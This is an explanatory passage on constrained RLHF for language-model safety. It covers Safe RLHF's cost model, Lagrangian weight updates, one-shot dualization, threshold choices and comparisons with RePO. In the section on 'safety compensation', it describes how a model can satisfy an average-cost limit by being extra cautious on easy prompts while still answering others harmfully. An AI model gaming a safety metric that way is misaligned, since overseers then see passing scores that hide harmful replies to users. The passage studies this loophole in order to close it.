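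Dai and colleagues therefore also had annotators label each reply as safe or unsafe. In training the cost model, they treated "unsafe" as a judgement that the reply was more harmful than an imaginary reply with a cost of zero, and "safe" as a judgement that it was less harmful. By the formula above, an annotator would then have a 50% chance of calling a reply unsafe if its cost is 0, about 95% if its cost is 3 and about 5% if its cost is −3. These percentages are approximate because the same scores also have to fit the rankings.

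With these labels, the annotation guidelines determine where zero lies. Annotators could call a reply safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, which include terrorism and child abuse but also "Controversial Topics, Politics". A developer who thinks a chatbot should discuss politics frankly would have to change the guidelines, because moving the threshold would affect all 14 categories at once.

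The boundary between safe and unsafe replies is also imprecise. The first cost model matched annotators' safety labels on 96% of test replies. The next two, trained partly on prompts the researchers wrote to provoke harmful replies, matched on about 85%.

### How Safe RLHF adjusts the weight

The researchers trained the model in three rounds, with a threshold of 0 in the first and −3 in the other two. They list these values among their settings but give no reason for them. Each round had its own cost model, so a cost of −3 did not mean quite the same thing in the second round as in the third.

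The weight λ follows a multiplicative version of the Lagrangian update:

new λ = λ × e^(αλ(C − d)),

where C is a running average of the cost, d is the threshold and α is the step size. With α = 0.04, λ = 1, an average cost of 2 and a threshold of −3, λ grows by a factor of e^0.2, or about 22%. If λ had already fallen to 0.1, it would grow by only 2%, so a weight that has become small recovers slowly.

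The program divides the combined score by 1 + λ so that the weights on reward and cost add up to 1, much as Roy and colleagues did with their game characters. On its own, the division would also weaken the KL penalty as λ grew, so the researchers put half of the penalty into the reward and half into the cost, which keeps its strength constant.

Annotators judged 53.08% of the model's replies to the test prompts harmful at the start and 2.45% after three rounds. They also found the model more helpful than at the start. Each round also added new prompts and annotations, so the constraint accounts for only part of the improvement.

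### The comparison with fixed weights

Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights on cost. GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, compared their replies with Alpaca-7B's:

| Fixed weight | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.5 | Helpfulness improved at the expense of harmlessness |
| 1 and 2 | Both improved, but less than with Safe RLHF |
| 5, 10 and 100 | Harmlessness improved at the expense of helpfulness |

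This looks like strong evidence for adjusting the weight, but it is hard to reconcile with the theory. The cautious and bold robots needed a mixture because several policies tied at the critical weight. With a KL penalty, there are no such ties. For any weight λ, exactly one policy is best, and it gives each reply a probability proportional to

(probability under the starting model) × e^((reward − λ × cost)/β).

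A fixed weight equal to the final λ of a Lagrangian run should therefore produce the same model, if training finds the best policy. The right weight may have been between those tested, for example 1.4. Or training may have stopped well short of the optimum, so that λ's earlier values affected the result. The researchers could have distinguished between these explanations by training another model with the weight fixed at λ's final value.

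### Computing the weight before training

The same formula lets a developer calculate the weight λ before training instead of adjusting it during training, as Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*. Their method collects replies from the starting model and scores each for helpfulness and safety. For any λ, the formula then predicts how often the best policy would give each reply, and therefore how safe that policy's replies would be on average. The developer solves a small convex problem to find the λ that meets the requirement, then trains the language model once with that weight.

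Suppose the starting model responds to a prompt in two ways, equally often. One is a risky answer with a helpfulness of 1 and a safety score of −1, and the other is a refusal with a helpfulness of 0 and a safety score of 1. Its average safety is 0. If β is 1, the formula makes refusals e^(2λ − 1) times as common as risky answers, which gives these results:

| Required average safety | Weight λ | Refusals | Average helpfulness |
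|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 75% | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.60 | 90% | 0.10 |

The developer can see the whole table before training anything, so the method also provides an estimate of the trade-off curve.

Huang and colleagues collected 128 replies from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B to each of 1,000 prompts. They tried eight requirements, and the trained models improved in safety by about as much as the method had predicted. Higher values of the weight λ made the models safer and less helpful. The method depends on the starting model sometimes giving acceptable replies. If only one reply in a thousand is safe, most sets of 128 will contain none, and the estimate of λ will be poor.

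The researchers state each requirement as a margin by which the new model's average safety score must exceed the starting model's. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt raises both averages equally, so a margin requires neither a natural zero nor safety labels. However, a margin doesn't show how safe the resulting model is. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports an average cost of 6.24 for Alpaca-7B, using the same cost model on similar prompts. Even a model that met the largest of the eight margins, 5.4 points, would probably still have an average cost above zero. Under the smallest margin, −1.4, the new model could be less safe than the starting model.

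### Zeros, floors and mixtures

Later work often sets the threshold to zero. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* does so "for simplicity" in its problem setup. Any threshold can be rewritten as zero by subtracting it from every cost, which leaves the constraint unchanged. But a developer who uses another team's cost model with a threshold of zero also adopts that team's definition of an unsafe reply.

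*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) reverses the roles, as the Census Bureau did, and maximises safety subject to a minimum for helpfulness. In one experiment, a policy chose between two candidate replies to each prompt. The minimum helpfulness score was −0.6473, and the starting policy scored −0.8867. On new prompts, the trained policy scored −0.6287 for helpfulness and −1.60 for safety. The starting policy's safety score was −1.90 on the training prompts. Both scores could improve because the starting policy was well below the trade-off curve. Since this result is for a single threshold, it can't be used to determine how much a higher minimum would have reduced safety.

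A developer can also use weights and thresholds together. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives soft objectives fixed preference weights and gives each constrained objective a multiplier that the program adjusts. This fits Ramirez and colleagues' advice to keep constraints for non-negotiable requirements. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead uses a fixed penalty for the safety constraint.

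*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and makes the trade-off while the model writes its reply. In principle, a company could tighten a threshold without retraining, which would make it much cheaper to try several.

### Safe replies that offset harmful ones

When costs can be negative, a limit on average cost lets safe replies offset harmful ones. A robot cannot have fewer than zero collisions, but a cost model can give a reply a negative cost. Peng and colleagues give the example of two replies with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a threshold of zero although the second reply is harmful. They call this "safety compensation". A model can lower its average cost by becoming more cautious with prompts it already handles safely, and so meet the threshold while still giving harmful replies to other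 prompts.

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every reply to have a cost of at most zero. They constrained the average cost instead because standard reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee a limit for every possible reply.

Peng and colleagues return to the original aim by penalizing only costs above zero. They replace each reply's cost with max(0, cost), so a reply at −10 counts as 0 and cannot offset the cost of an unsafe one. In each batch, the program trains on the safe replies for helpfulness alone and penalizes only the unsafe ones. The penalty weight grows whenever a batch contains an unsafe reply, up to a maximum that the developer sets, and never falls. If every reply became safe, the weight would have no effect.

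In one experiment, they started from a model whose average cost was already below zero even though nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Training with a limit on the average made it no safer, since it already met the limit. Training with their method, called RePO, reduced the number of unsafe replies. They also compared the two approaches on ordinary starting models:

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe replies (cost model) | Safe replies (GPT-4) |
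|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

Llama3.2-3B trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost almost seven points below zero, but nearly a quarter of its replies had costs above zero. RePO also did better on helpfulness, raising it slightly for both starting models, while Safe RLHF lowered it.

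RePO had the lower average cost in both comparisons, so some of its advantage may come from being stricter overall. Lowering the threshold for Safe RLHF would probably have reduced its unsafe replies too. The cost model's percentages also favor RePO, because RePO was trained against that model. GPT-4 judged partly different prompts and rated far fewer replies as safe. On Alpaca-7B, the cost model scored Safe RLHF as safer than a third method, SACPO, by 91% to 81%, but GPT-4 scored SACPO as safer by 60% to 51%. A developer who sets a limit on every reply still relies on a score that may differ from other judges' ratings.

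*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces the plain limit on expected cost with a guarantee, which must hold with high probability, that the model meets its limit. It applies this to three models with up to 3 billion parameters, again with a threshold of zero. The guarantee protects against a model that passes by luck on a small set of prompts, a problem the hospital also had with short tests. But if the guarantee concerns the average cost, low-cost replies can still offset high-cost ones, and a model that always gave the two replies in Peng and colleagues' example would pass with near certainty.
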